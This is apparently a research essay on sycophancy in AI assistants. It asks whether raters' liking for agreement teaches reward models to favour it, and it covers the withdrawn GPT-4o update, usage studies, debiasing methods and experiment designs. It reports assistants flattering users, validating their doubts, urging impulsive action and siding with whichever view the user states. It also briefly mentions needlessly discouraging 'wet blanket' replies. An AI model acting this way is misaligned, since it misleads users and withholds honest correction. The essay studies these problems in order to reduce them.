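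A matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase appeared in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. When a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than without either. Long conversations with personal content raised agreement somewhat, even when they came from a different user.

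Each model was the same with and without the profile, so ratings can't explain the difference. Earlier ratings might still explain why a model uses information about a person to agree with them. The same profile could help it produce an explanation of lightning that the man with the oak would find convincing. The profiles and users were artificial, and real memories may be less complete and have less effect.

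The models' behaviour without a profile is harder to separate from rater psychology. They agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages when the user seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Raters also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to criticism. A model could have learned this pattern from raters' choices or from ordinary text, since people tend not to argue with someone who has made it clear they won't listen.

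### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in which users' ratings may have made a deployed assistant more sycophantic. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

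OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply.

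OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small trial, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI relied on the trial and test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

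This is a case of author-coupled labelling, since the person who presses the button has normally written the prompt. The assistant became more sycophantic after OpenAI gave such ratings more influence, as the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues predicts. But OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no comparison version trained on outsiders' ratings of the same replies. The episode would support the conjecture better if OpenAI's main reward signal came from outside raters than if it came from, say, automatic checks of accuracy, but OpenAI did not say what that signal consisted of.

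Thumbs data also differ from preference comparisons because a thumbs-up rates a single reply and comes only from users who choose to give one. It can reflect how they felt about the conversation as much as the quality of the answer. Much of what OpenAI described was encouragement and emotional validation, which people may reward whether or not the assistant shares their opinions. Even if thumbs-ups caused the whole problem, flattery could explain them at least as well as similarity-attraction.

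User feedback also helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update. People may approve of individual agreeable replies and still dislike the resulting assistant, which is presumably why the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Deployed assistants in 2026

In recent tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 models given no user profile agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of their replies, depending on the model. Raters' psychology can't easily explain so wide a range unless the companies' raters differ a great deal, so developers' choices about data and training probably matter more. The test messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so everyday rates should be lower.

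Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports rates of sycophancy in actual use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for conversations about spirituality.

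An assistant can rarely look up who is right on these subjects, and similarity-attraction is strongest where people can't check their views. But Anthropic explains the relationship figure differently. Claude hears only one side of the story, and users objected to its replies in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all the advice conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under this pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to be warm.

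To reduce the problem, Anthropic generated artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in similar ways. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained this way, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice and also improved on other subjects.

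Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models. The test also used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and chance alone could make a later model look better on examples chosen that way. If the training did work, developers can reduce sycophancy without collecting new human ratings. Human ratings could still have helped cause the sycophancy, since a remedy doesn't have to act on the original cause.

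Reducing agreement can also go too far. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but found that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

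## Controls on the replies: holding answer quality fixed

A "wet blanket" reply differs from a flattering one in tone as well as in how it judges the user's claim, and most mixed pairs have the same problem. A rater who picks the two-metre reply about the oak may like hearing that lightning never strikes twice, or may prefer a short, friendly answer to a long explanation of a mistake. To find out whether raters reward agreement itself, researchers have to keep the rest of the replies the same or adjust for the differences statistically.

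### What comes with a correction

Correcting somebody takes more words than agreeing. The two-metre reply can go straight to the answer, but the correcting reply has to say that the man is wrong, explain why, and then give advice he didn't ask for. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter, or about twenty words, after adjustment for the model and the post. This difference hides some of raters' preference for agreement if they like long replies, and exaggerates it if they like short ones.

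The replies also differ in confidence, since a polite correction often begins with a hedge. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. They also had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems. The oldest reward model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. A reward model that penalizes length could prefer the two-metre reply without giving any weight to agreement.

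### Matched replies

The most direct remedy is to write two replies with the same facts, length and tone, and reverse only the verdict. This can't work for the oak example, because the verdict on whether lightning strikes twice is itself a fact. Suppose the man asks whether a lightning conductor for his barn is worth the money. Both replies give the price, the risk of a strike and the cost of rebuilding, in the same order and equally politely, but the first advises him to buy a conductor and the second advises him not to. If he has said that conductors are a waste of money and raters prefer the second reply, then length, warmth and factual detail can't be the reason.

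Two replies that state the same facts can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. If a lightning conductor costs very little and the barn is valuable, the facts support buying one, and a reply that advises against it draws a poor conclusion. Matching also makes the replies less realistic. If the researcher shortens a correction by removing its explanation, it becomes worse than the one a good assistant would write, and the Claude 2 reward model nearly always scored such bare corrections below a false reply. Lengthening the agreeing reply instead would, on a factual question, probably add more bad reasons. Matched pairs are therefore better for measuring the effect of a verdict than for predicting what raters will do with ordinary replies.

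Researchers who need hundreds of pairs usually ask a language model to rewrite existing replies, and it tends to change more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each reply twice. The first rewrite reverses the feature under study and the second restores it. Researchers then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both have been through the model, so any polish it adds should appear in both.

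They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores for typos, and the first letter should make no difference. One review full of typos scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

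The method works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. Agreement probably breaks the first condition, because a model is likely to add enthusiasm when it rewrites a reply to agree with the user and remove it when it rewrites a reply to disagree. The second rewrite won't cancel that difference.

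Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to produce the pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply about half the time. Their sample agreeable reply to a question about the benefits of exercise tells the user they are "absolutely right to ask" and praises their insight, but says almost nothing about health. Raters who rejected replies like this may have disliked the gushing or wanted more information. So the even split doesn't show that people are indifferent to agreement, because they could have liked the agreement but disliked the gushing enough to offset it.

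Reber and colleagues found that adding a feature to replies that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it from replies that have it. Turning real corrections into agreement might therefore change raters' choices more or less than turning real agreement into correction. A researcher who starts from only one kind of reply could miss this difference.

### Questions with and without a right answer

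When a question has a known answer, researchers know which reply is accurate. They can also keep the possible answers fixed and change only what the user suggests, as Fein and colleagues did with questions their reward models could already answer.

Results for correct suggestions help distinguish sycophancy from other errors. One Llama-based reward model kept the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but went along with a wrong suggestion 58% of the time, and agreement with the user is the obvious explanation. The oldest model went along with wrong suggestions about as often, but it kept the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user had suggested it, which a preference for agreement can't explain. Any suggestion seems to have disrupted this model's choices, perhaps because it had got many of the questions right by luck, so its errors are poor evidence of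 sycophancy.

Human raters may not know the answer that the researcher knows, so they can choose a wrong reply because they believe it is correct. Similarity-attraction is also weaker on matters of fact, so a test that uses only questions with known answers is biased against similarity-attraction as an explanation.

On contested questions, neither the agreeing nor the disagreeing reply is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label a claim "contested" only if there is substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, and they label claims that rest on faith or values separately. If raters prefer the agreeing reply on contested questions, ignorance of the facts can't explain the preference. But the preference isn't evidence of sycophancy either, since there was no error to correct. It would matter for sycophancy only if a reward model learned from these choices to favour agreement and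 then did so on factual questions too, such as those about lightning.

Using both factual and contested questions gives a better test than using either alone. If raters reward agreement because they can't spot errors, they should prefer it on difficult factual questions, but less on easy ones and little on contested ones. If they are attracted to shared opinions, the preference should be strongest on contested questions. One side of a contested question may still have the better-written reply or be favored by most raters, so the test should also reverse the user's opinion to control for both.

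### Reversing the user's view

In this design, raters see the same two replies, word for word, after different prompts. In the barn example, reply A advises the man to buy the conductor and reply B advises him not to. One group sees the replies after he says he wants a conductor, another after he says conductors are a waste of money, and a third after he asks without giving a view. If A is longer, warmer or better argued than B, that is true for all three groups.

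Suppose raters choose A 62% of the time when the man agrees with it and 41% when he disagrees. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(62/38), or 0.49, in the first case and ln(41/59), or −0.36, in the second. If A's general appeal and the effect of mirroring the user add up, then

general preference for A + effect of mirroring = 0.49

general preference for A − effect of mirroring = −0.36

The general preference for A is half the sum of the two log-odds, about 0.06, and the effect of mirroring is half their difference, about 0.43. On these figures, raters would choose A about 52% of the time if the man's view made no difference. If the replies were otherwise equally appealing, raters would choose the one that matched his view a little over 60% of the time.

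With 200 independent choices after each prompt, the 95% interval for the effect of mirroring would run from about 0.23 to 0.63, which is wide but excludes zero. The interval for the general preference would run from −0.14 to 0.26. That includes zero, so we couldn't tell from the same experiment which reply people liked better.

The group that saw no opinion provides a check on the addition, since it should choose A about 52% of the time. If it chose A 60% of the time instead, its log-odds would be 0.41, and the man's support for A would have added only 0.08, while his opposition would have taken away 0.77. Perhaps he expressed one opinion more forcefully than the other, or raters found one more believable.

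Even with this group, finding out whether agreement attracts raters or disagreement repels them still takes a third reply with no position on conductors.

Identical replies also can't refer to the man's opinion, because "You're right" would make no sense after a prompt without a view. The design therefore tests unstated agreement, while real assistants often say that they agree. Raters may also find a reply rude or inattentive if it contradicts the man without mentioning what he said, and some of the 0.43 could be a penalty for that. In the other direction, a man who has already decided against a conductor may get more use out of the arguments for one, so a thoughtful rater might reward B less.

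Researchers have used the same idea to test assistants. Yao and colleagues summarize a study of how 11 models respond to moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. An assistant that does this can't be following a fixed moral view. But the test measures only what assistants say, so it doesn't show whether raters taught them to say it.

The 0.43 doesn't show whether raters preferred replies that matched their own opinions or replies that matched the user's. If the raters wrote the prompts and expressed their real opinions in them, both preferences favour the same reply.

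If a researcher assigns the prompts to outside raters at random, both groups should contain much the same mix of opinions, so the opinions they already hold can't produce the 0.43. But the man's statement might persuade a rater who had never thought about conductors, and that rater would then prefer the reply that matches the newly formed belief. Self-agreement could also be strong despite the 0.06, because the outside raters' preferences would cancel if half strongly favoured conductors and half strongly opposed them. To separate the two tendencies, the researcher needs to know what each rater believed beforehand.

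### Adjusting for what researchers can't match

Researchers who work with existing preference data cannot change the replies, so they usually measure the other features and adjust for them. Sharma and colleagues did this by fitting a regression to crowdworkers' choices.

A regression can separate the effects of agreement and warmth only if some replies have one without the other. If nearly every agreeing reply is warm and nearly every correction is cool, the estimates depend on a handful of unusual replies, which may be unusual in other ways. A regression also can't adjust for a feature that nobody measured. Correlated features can badly mislead researchers. When Reber and colleagues compared leading reward models' scores for long and short replies, length seemed to matter much more than it did when they used double rewriting. They suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models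 may come from such simple comparisons.

Language models usually measure answer quality, and their errors add bias as well as noise. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation where length has no effect on people's preferences, but longer replies tend to have better content. A standard reward model given only a noisy measure of content quality put a positive weight on length, because length helped predict the quality that the measure had missed.

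In the same way, agreement can seem to influence raters when it does not. Suppose raters always choose the true reply. The user is right in 70% of mixed pairs, and a language model correctly identifies the true reply 80% of the time. When the model labels the agreeing reply as true, it is right 90% of the time (0.56 / 0.62), so raters choose that reply 90% of the time. When it labels the correction as true, it is right only 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38), so raters choose the correction 63% of the time. Someone who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that raters are biased towards agreement as well as caring about truth.

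Comparing agreeing and correcting replies that the raters themselves marked as equally good can hide bias if agreement affects the marks. Biased assimilation and halo effects both make an agreeing reply seem better. If agreement influences choices only in this way, it makes no difference to the choice between replies that a rater considers equally good, and the comparison shows no bias even if the bias is large.

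The result could even have the wrong sign. If an agreeing reply gets the same mark as a correction partly because it agrees, it is probably worse in some other respect. A rater who notices that weakness when making the final choice will pick the correction and seem to dislike agreement. To estimate the whole effect of agreement, researchers need a measure of quality that agreement can't influence, such as a check of the facts against a reference work.

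### Training reward models to ignore agreement

Developers can also use pairs that differ mainly in one feature to change what a reward model rewards. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched ordinary preference data for pairs in which neither reply was sycophantic. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing reply to make it sycophantic, kept the original winner as the winner, and trained existing reward models further on the new pairs. They did the same for length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness.

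On average, the extra training reduced the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human raters from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic reply a little less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose it even less often.

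Whether that is a failure depends on what the reward model is for. If raters favour agreement when they shouldn't, a reward model that matched them perfectly would have the same fault. But raters probably had good reason to choose some of the sycophantic replies. The reward model may also have learned to penalise sycophantic replies even when the user was right, because the sycophantic reply lost in every training pair.

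*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) keeps a model from learning to disagree with everybody by making two training pairs from each trivia question, one in which the user believes a wrong answer and one in which the user believes the correct one. The experiment trained assistants directly on the pairs, without a reward model, but the same balance would suit reward-model training.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of replies that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and labels them as ties. In the barn example, developers could label A and B as a tie after all three prompts if the two replies were equally good. That would train a reward model to give no credit for mirroring the user, without training it to score corrections higher.

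Other methods work on data that developers already have. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalized a reward model during training if it treated replies with an unwanted feature differently, on the whole, from replies without it. One version made this comparison across all replies. Another made it separately within the preferred replies and within the rejected ones, so the model could still score preferred replies higher even if the feature was more common among them.

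To test for sycophancy, the researchers used prompts in which the user tentatively suggested an answer, and they put "Yes, you are right" at the start of 80% of winning replies and 20% of losing ones. They then trained an assistant with each reward model and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the second to 19.78%. But the user's suggestion was always correct, so the phrase was always true. The experiment therefore shows that the method can suppress a stock phrase, but not that the assistant would correct a user who was wrong.

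*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal summary of each reply into two parts and uses only the first to score the reply. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever makes the predictions accurate, so that information about quality ends up in the first part and irrelevant features end up in the second. Developers don't have to name the irrelevant features in advance.

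The researchers tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winning replies and 20% of losing ones in Anthropic's preference data. In the test data, they added it to winners and losers equally often. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than when it trained on the original data, while theirs was only 1.7 points lower. They call the phrase sycophantic, but it doesn't endorse anything the user believes, so a reward model could learn to ignore it and still prefer the two-metre reply.

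Planted phrases are convenient because a computer can count them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise measures biases by counting characters, paragraphs and exclamation marks. Agreement is harder to isolate because it depends on what both the user and the reply mean, and because a reply that agrees with the user is often also correct.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long replies. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model expressed more confidence in its answers and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty didn't raise confidence or lower accuracy. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, even though endorsing a user tends to take fewer words than criticizing one.

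They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of replies can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or only replaced it with another, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The difference may appear only in the new replies that an assistant produces after training. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a replacement. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train an assistant or select its replies, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting replies. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their reward models only on existing replies, so their results don't show whether an assistant trained with these models would flatter people less or just please them in another way.

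## Controls on the rater: whose opinion is being matched

An experimenter who asks raters for their opinions in advance can tell whether they prefer replies that match those opinions or replies that side with the user, as long as some raters disagree with the user whose prompt they are judging. Reversing the user's view can't separate these two preferences.

The nearest existing data come from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, from a list of 20 that included gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, participants read an often loaded question adapted from a Reddit post, along with an AI model's reply. Some replies argued for one side, and others gave each side a paragraph. Participants then said how much they approved of the reply, and the researchers converted their answers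 to a scale from 0 to 1.

Participants on the conservative side of an issue gave an average of 0.74 to replies that argued their side and 0.47 to replies that argued the other. On the liberal side, the averages were 0.75 and 0.48. Both gaps are 0.27, slightly more than one step on the five-step scale. The participants hadn't written the questions, so people can strongly favour their own opinions even when rating replies to questions that someone else wrote.

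Approval of the two-sided replies was 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, almost as high as for replies on their own side. The two-sided replies scored about 0.21 higher than the opposing ones and only 0.06 lower than those that fully agreed. Rosenbaum would have expected something like this, though a two-sided reply also contains the rater's own view, so it isn't really neutral.

Stray and colleagues did not test whether raters prefer replies that side with the user. Their regression controls for how loaded a question was, but not for which side it favoured. They have published each rater's position and the leaning of each question and reply, so other researchers could use the same data to estimate both the effect of agreeing with the rater and the effect of agreeing with the user. Those data wouldn't cover factual errors, because all 20 issues are about values. Participants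 also never said how much they liked the source.

### Crossing the rater's view with the user's

An experiment to test the attraction explanation could begin as Byrne's did, with a survey about a week before the main task. The survey would mix questions about lightning and the other test topics with unrelated ones on, say, food and public transport. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) warns that people give socially desirable answers to surveys about their biases, and that such surveys make workers aware that someone is evaluating them. The unrelated questions should make the purpose harder to guess. Eder and colleagues also worded two of their four questions on each topic in the opposite direction, to offset any habit of agreeing with everything, and revealed the purpose only at the end.

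*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju) proposes asking workers for their opinions after the task instead. Workers would first label statements on topics such as abortion as biased or neutral, then give their own opinions. This avoids making them guarded, but it is risky here because the replies can change raters' minds. Someone who picked the correction might report a belief they had just learned from it.

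In the main task, raters would choose between two matched replies to the man with the barn, one advising him to buy a lightning conductor and the other advising him not to. The experimenter would decide at random which view he states. A simple model of the choices is

log-odds of choosing "buy" = a + s × R + u × U

where R is 1 if the rater favours conductors and −1 if the rater opposes them, and U does the same for the user. The general appeal of the "buy" reply is a, while s measures self-agreement and u measures siding with the user. Suppose the share of raters who choose "buy" is as follows:

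| | User wants a conductor | User thinks it a waste of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rater favours conductors | 60% | 55% |
| Rater opposes conductors | 45% | 40% |

The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.20 in the top row, and −0.20 and −0.41 in the bottom row. Half the difference between the row averages gives an s of about 0.30, and half the difference between the column averages gives a u of about 0.10. In this example, self-agreement is about three times as strong as siding with the user. If raters had judged only prompts that stated their own opinions, the researcher would have had only the 60% and the 40%. The combined effect would still be 0.41, but the researcher couldn't have told how much of it came from self-agreement and how much from siding with the user.

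The estimate of s is less reliable than the estimate of u because raters bring their own opinions. People who favour conductors may own barns, or may like any cautious advice. Using many topics would help, since a cautious rater won't hold the cautious opinion on all of them. On an obscure question, the experimenter could create the opinions by randomly giving each rater one of two opposing articles, and correct any false impressions afterwards.

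To find out whether agreement attracts raters or disagreement repels them, an experimenter could randomly assign each member of a separate group to score a single reply that says "buy", says "don't buy" or takes no position.

Factual questions need the same crossing, with true and false beliefs in place of the two opinions. The most useful raters are those who know that lightning can strike twice and judge replies to a user who denies it, and those who think it can't and judge replies to a user who knows it can. Few raters may hold the false belief, so the experimenter could use the advance survey to recruit equal numbers of believers and non-believers before the task.

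### Four changes to the rating task

An experiment could compare people who rate replies to their own prompts with people who rate replies to someone else's. Raters would write prompts about their own opinions and judge the replies. Strangers, half of whom share the writer's opinion and half of whom oppose it, would then judge the same prompts and replies. If the strangers who disagree with the writer choose differently from those who agree, their opinions are the likely reason. Any difference between the writers and the strangers who agree with them must have another explanation, such as that writers enjoy being told they were right or know better what they wanted to ask.

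Outside raters can't easily stand in for the user. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had people talk to AI systems and rate how much they liked the conversation. Outside raters then scored 96 of these conversations as if they had been the user. Their preferences correlated with the users' at only .14 for conversations about emotional experiences and .35 for those about factual topics. The outside raters also agreed poorly with one another, which would weaken any correlation.

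The experimenter could ask another group of authors to write as invented users whose opinions they don't share, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers probably did. If these authors still choose replies that support the invented user, they are siding with that user's opinions rather than their own.

The second change is to hide the user's opinion from some of the strangers, who would see only a question about conductors. If these strangers still prefer the reply that matches their own view, they can't be siding with the user. The experimenter can't hide an opinion from the person who wrote it, but some authors could ask their question without stating a view.

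A third change is to vary who raters think wrote the replies. The experimenter would tell some raters that people wrote them and others that AI systems did, and leave the replies unsigned for the rest. If raters are attracted to the source, the reply that matches their opinion should gain more votes when they think a person wrote it. Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings overall when they labelled AI advice as human, but higher ratings for both replies wouldn't change which one wins. The experimenter should also tell some raters that two people wrote one reply each, and others that one person wrote both as alternative drafts. If the second group still prefers the matching reply, that preference can't come from liking one author more than another.

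Finally, the experimenter could let some raters look up facts. The analysis should compare all the raters who were allowed to do so with all those who weren't, because raters who use the permission are probably more careful to begin with. A search tool built for the experiment would record what they read. It could also limit what they see, an option that *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) discusses for crowdsourced fact-checking. A third group could receive the relevant page from a reference work. Looking things up should make less difference on contested questions, because no page settles them.

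### What each explanation predicts

The table covers matched replies without compliments, so "flattery" here means only that authors enjoy being told they are right. Each entry gives the reply an explanation favours, or how the explanation's effect would change.

| Test | Similarity-attraction | Biased assimilation | Siding with the user | Flattery | Failure to notice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
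| Rater knows the truth, stranger states the myth | Correction | Correction | Reply accepting the myth | No effect | Correction |
| Rater believes the myth, stranger states the truth | Reply accepting the myth | Reply accepting the myth | True reply | No effect | No effect |
| Rater has no opinion, stranger states one | No effect | No effect | Reply matching the stranger | No effect | No effect |
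| Contested question, stranger's view hidden | Reply matching the rater | Reply matching the rater | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Author judges instead of a like-minded stranger | No change | No change | No change | Agreement gains votes | No change |
| Two people sign the replies, instead of nobody | Reply matching the rater gains votes | No change | No change | Unclear | No change |
| Rater who believed the myth can check facts | Weaker if the belief changes | Weaker if the belief changes | No change | No change | Fewer errors |
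| One source shares the rater's views on other subjects | That source's reply | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Siding with the user is the easiest explanation to identify, because only it predicts that a rater who didn't write the question, and who knows the user believes a myth, will choose the reply that accepts it. Comparing raters who wrote the question with others who share their opinion isolates the effect of flattery, though the question writers may also choose differently because they understand their own question better.

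Similarity-attraction and biased assimilation make the same prediction in most rows. Fact-checking can't distinguish them, because a rater who learns that lightning can strike twice no longer shares an opinion with the source of the myth. Only the two tests that vary the source can distinguish them. If neither signing the replies nor agreement on other subjects makes a difference, biased assimilation becomes a much better explanation than similarity-attraction.

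Biased assimilation is also hard to tell from an honest mistake. A rater who believes the myth may read both replies with equal care and choose the one that accepts it because it seems true. Having raters score the reasoning separately would help a little. A rater who is only mistaken about lightning should still notice that one argument is better organized or cites better evidence, while a biased rater should find fault with those features too.

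### Why measuring liking is not enough

After choosing, raters would say how much they would like each source and want to work with it, using the two questions that make up Byrne's attraction score. They would also rate how similar the source seemed to them and how accurate its reply was. Researchers often run a mediation analysis on such answers, as in the shape experiment. They hold liking constant and attribute to liking whatever part of the effect of agreement disappears.

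That conclusion can be wrong even with perfect measurements. Suppose agreement makes a reply seem better reasoned, raters choose on the basis of the reasoning alone, and they also happen to like people who reason well:

perceived reasoning = agreement + e

liking = perceived reasoning + n

tendency to choose = perceived reasoning

Here e and n are unrelated random variation of equal size. Agreement raises the tendency to choose a reply by 1. With liking held constant, the estimated effect falls to 0.5, and the other half is wrongly attributed to liking, which has no effect on choices. Liking appears to matter because it carries information about how good the reasoning seemed.

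Causation may also run the other way, since people who have just picked a reply may then decide that they like whoever wrote it. Numaya and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. The more similar users thought an AI system's style was to their own, the more they liked the conversation, with correlations of .75 and .67 in the two kinds of conversation. But outsiders' ratings of the similarity did not significantly predict how much users liked the conversation (−.19 and .19). The outsiders may have missed something about the users' style, or the users may have seen similarity in conversations because they had enjoyed them.

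Asking raters more questions is unlikely to solve the problem. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether each reply was fair, summarized the issue well, included their view or was biased against it, and the answers were all correlated. Earlier research on news found a similar pattern for judgements of accuracy, fairness and honesty.

It would be better to change liking directly, which the advance survey makes possible. The experimenter already knows each rater's views on a dozen unrelated issues, and could show the rater two invented people, one who agrees with them on nine and another who agrees on three. The rater would then choose between two replies to a question on which they have no opinion, with each reply attributed at random to one of the two people. Biased assimilation can't affect the choice, since neither reply supports or threatens a belief. If raters still prefer the reply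 from the person more like them, similarity to the source can influence judgements of written work.

Even this wouldn't prove that liking was responsible, because raters might think people who share their views are better informed, as participants in the shape experiment did. A second version could use hobbies instead of opinions, since a shared hobby would be less informative about someone's ability.

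### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Suppose raters choose the matching reply 55% of the time and would choose it 50% of the time if they had no bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The 0.25 is the variance of an even choice between two replies, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected.

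Comparisons by the same rater aren't independent, because some people choose matching replies more often than others do. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each rater always chooses the same way. If it is .05 and each rater makes 20 comparisons, the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × .05, or 1.95. The experimenter then needs about 1,530 comparisons from 77 raters.

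People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This would happen if people had a settled preference but randomly chose against it one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An underlying preference of 55% would then appear as 53%. Detecting that 53% preference would take about 2,180 independent comparisons, or about 4,250 if each rater made 20. This estimate is rough because it relies on ten people judging a different kind of reply, but it suggests that 1,530 comparisons may be too few.

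Detecting a difference between conditions requires even more comparisons. If raters choose the matching reply 55% of the time when the replies are signed by people and 50% when they are unsigned, each condition needs about 1,560 independent comparisons. Comparisons by the same rater are not independent, so at 20 per rater the total rises to roughly 6,100, from about 300 people. The total would be lower if each rater judged replies in both conditions, because individual leanings would partly cancel out.

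Testing whether a difference of this size is five points larger for authors than for strangers takes four groups and about 24,500 comparisons. The four changes give 18 combinations, excluding those that would require hiding authors' own views from them. An experimenter can spread raters across all 18 and still measure the overall effect of each change, but should decide in advance which few combinations to examine more closely.

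### Training reward models on each group's choices

A bias in raters matters for sycophancy only if a reward model learns it. In a second stage, researchers would train one set of reward models on the authors' choices and another on the strangers'. Since both groups judged the same prompts and replies, only the choices would differ. This would directly test the author-coupling conjecture.

Researchers could then measure reward tilt as Shapira and colleagues did, by comparing scores for agreeing and correcting replies to new prompts. The prompts should come in pairs that state opposite views. If self-agreement drives the authors' choices, their reward models should give higher scores to replies that agree with whichever view the user states, while the strangers' models should give higher scores to replies that match the most common opinion among the strangers, whatever the user says. If the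 strangers' models also score replies higher for agreeing with the user, then either the strangers were probably siding with the user or many of them shared the authors' opinions.

Some of the reward models should be trained only on contested questions and then tested on factual ones. If they scored agreement higher on the factual prompts, that would show that a harmless-looking preference between opinions had extended to factual claims, such as those about lightning.

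A few thousand choices may be enough to measure a bias in people but too few to train a good reward model from scratch. Researchers could instead start from an existing reward model and measure how much each set of choices changes its bias. They should also repeat the training several times for each group, because small differences in training can produce reward models with different biases even with the same data.

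### When raters agree with one another

Developers often check preference data by measuring how often raters agree. This catches careless raters, but not a bias that most raters share. If each rater has a 50% chance of choosing the two-metre reply about the oak, two raters will agree half the time. If each has a 90% chance, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The data look more reliable because the raters make the same mistake more often. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the majority would remove the meteorologists first. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) also points out that labels can be biased even when workers agree completely.

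*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a more general account, developed for raters who work under strain. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of reply by δ, then

average preference = unbiased preference + f × δ

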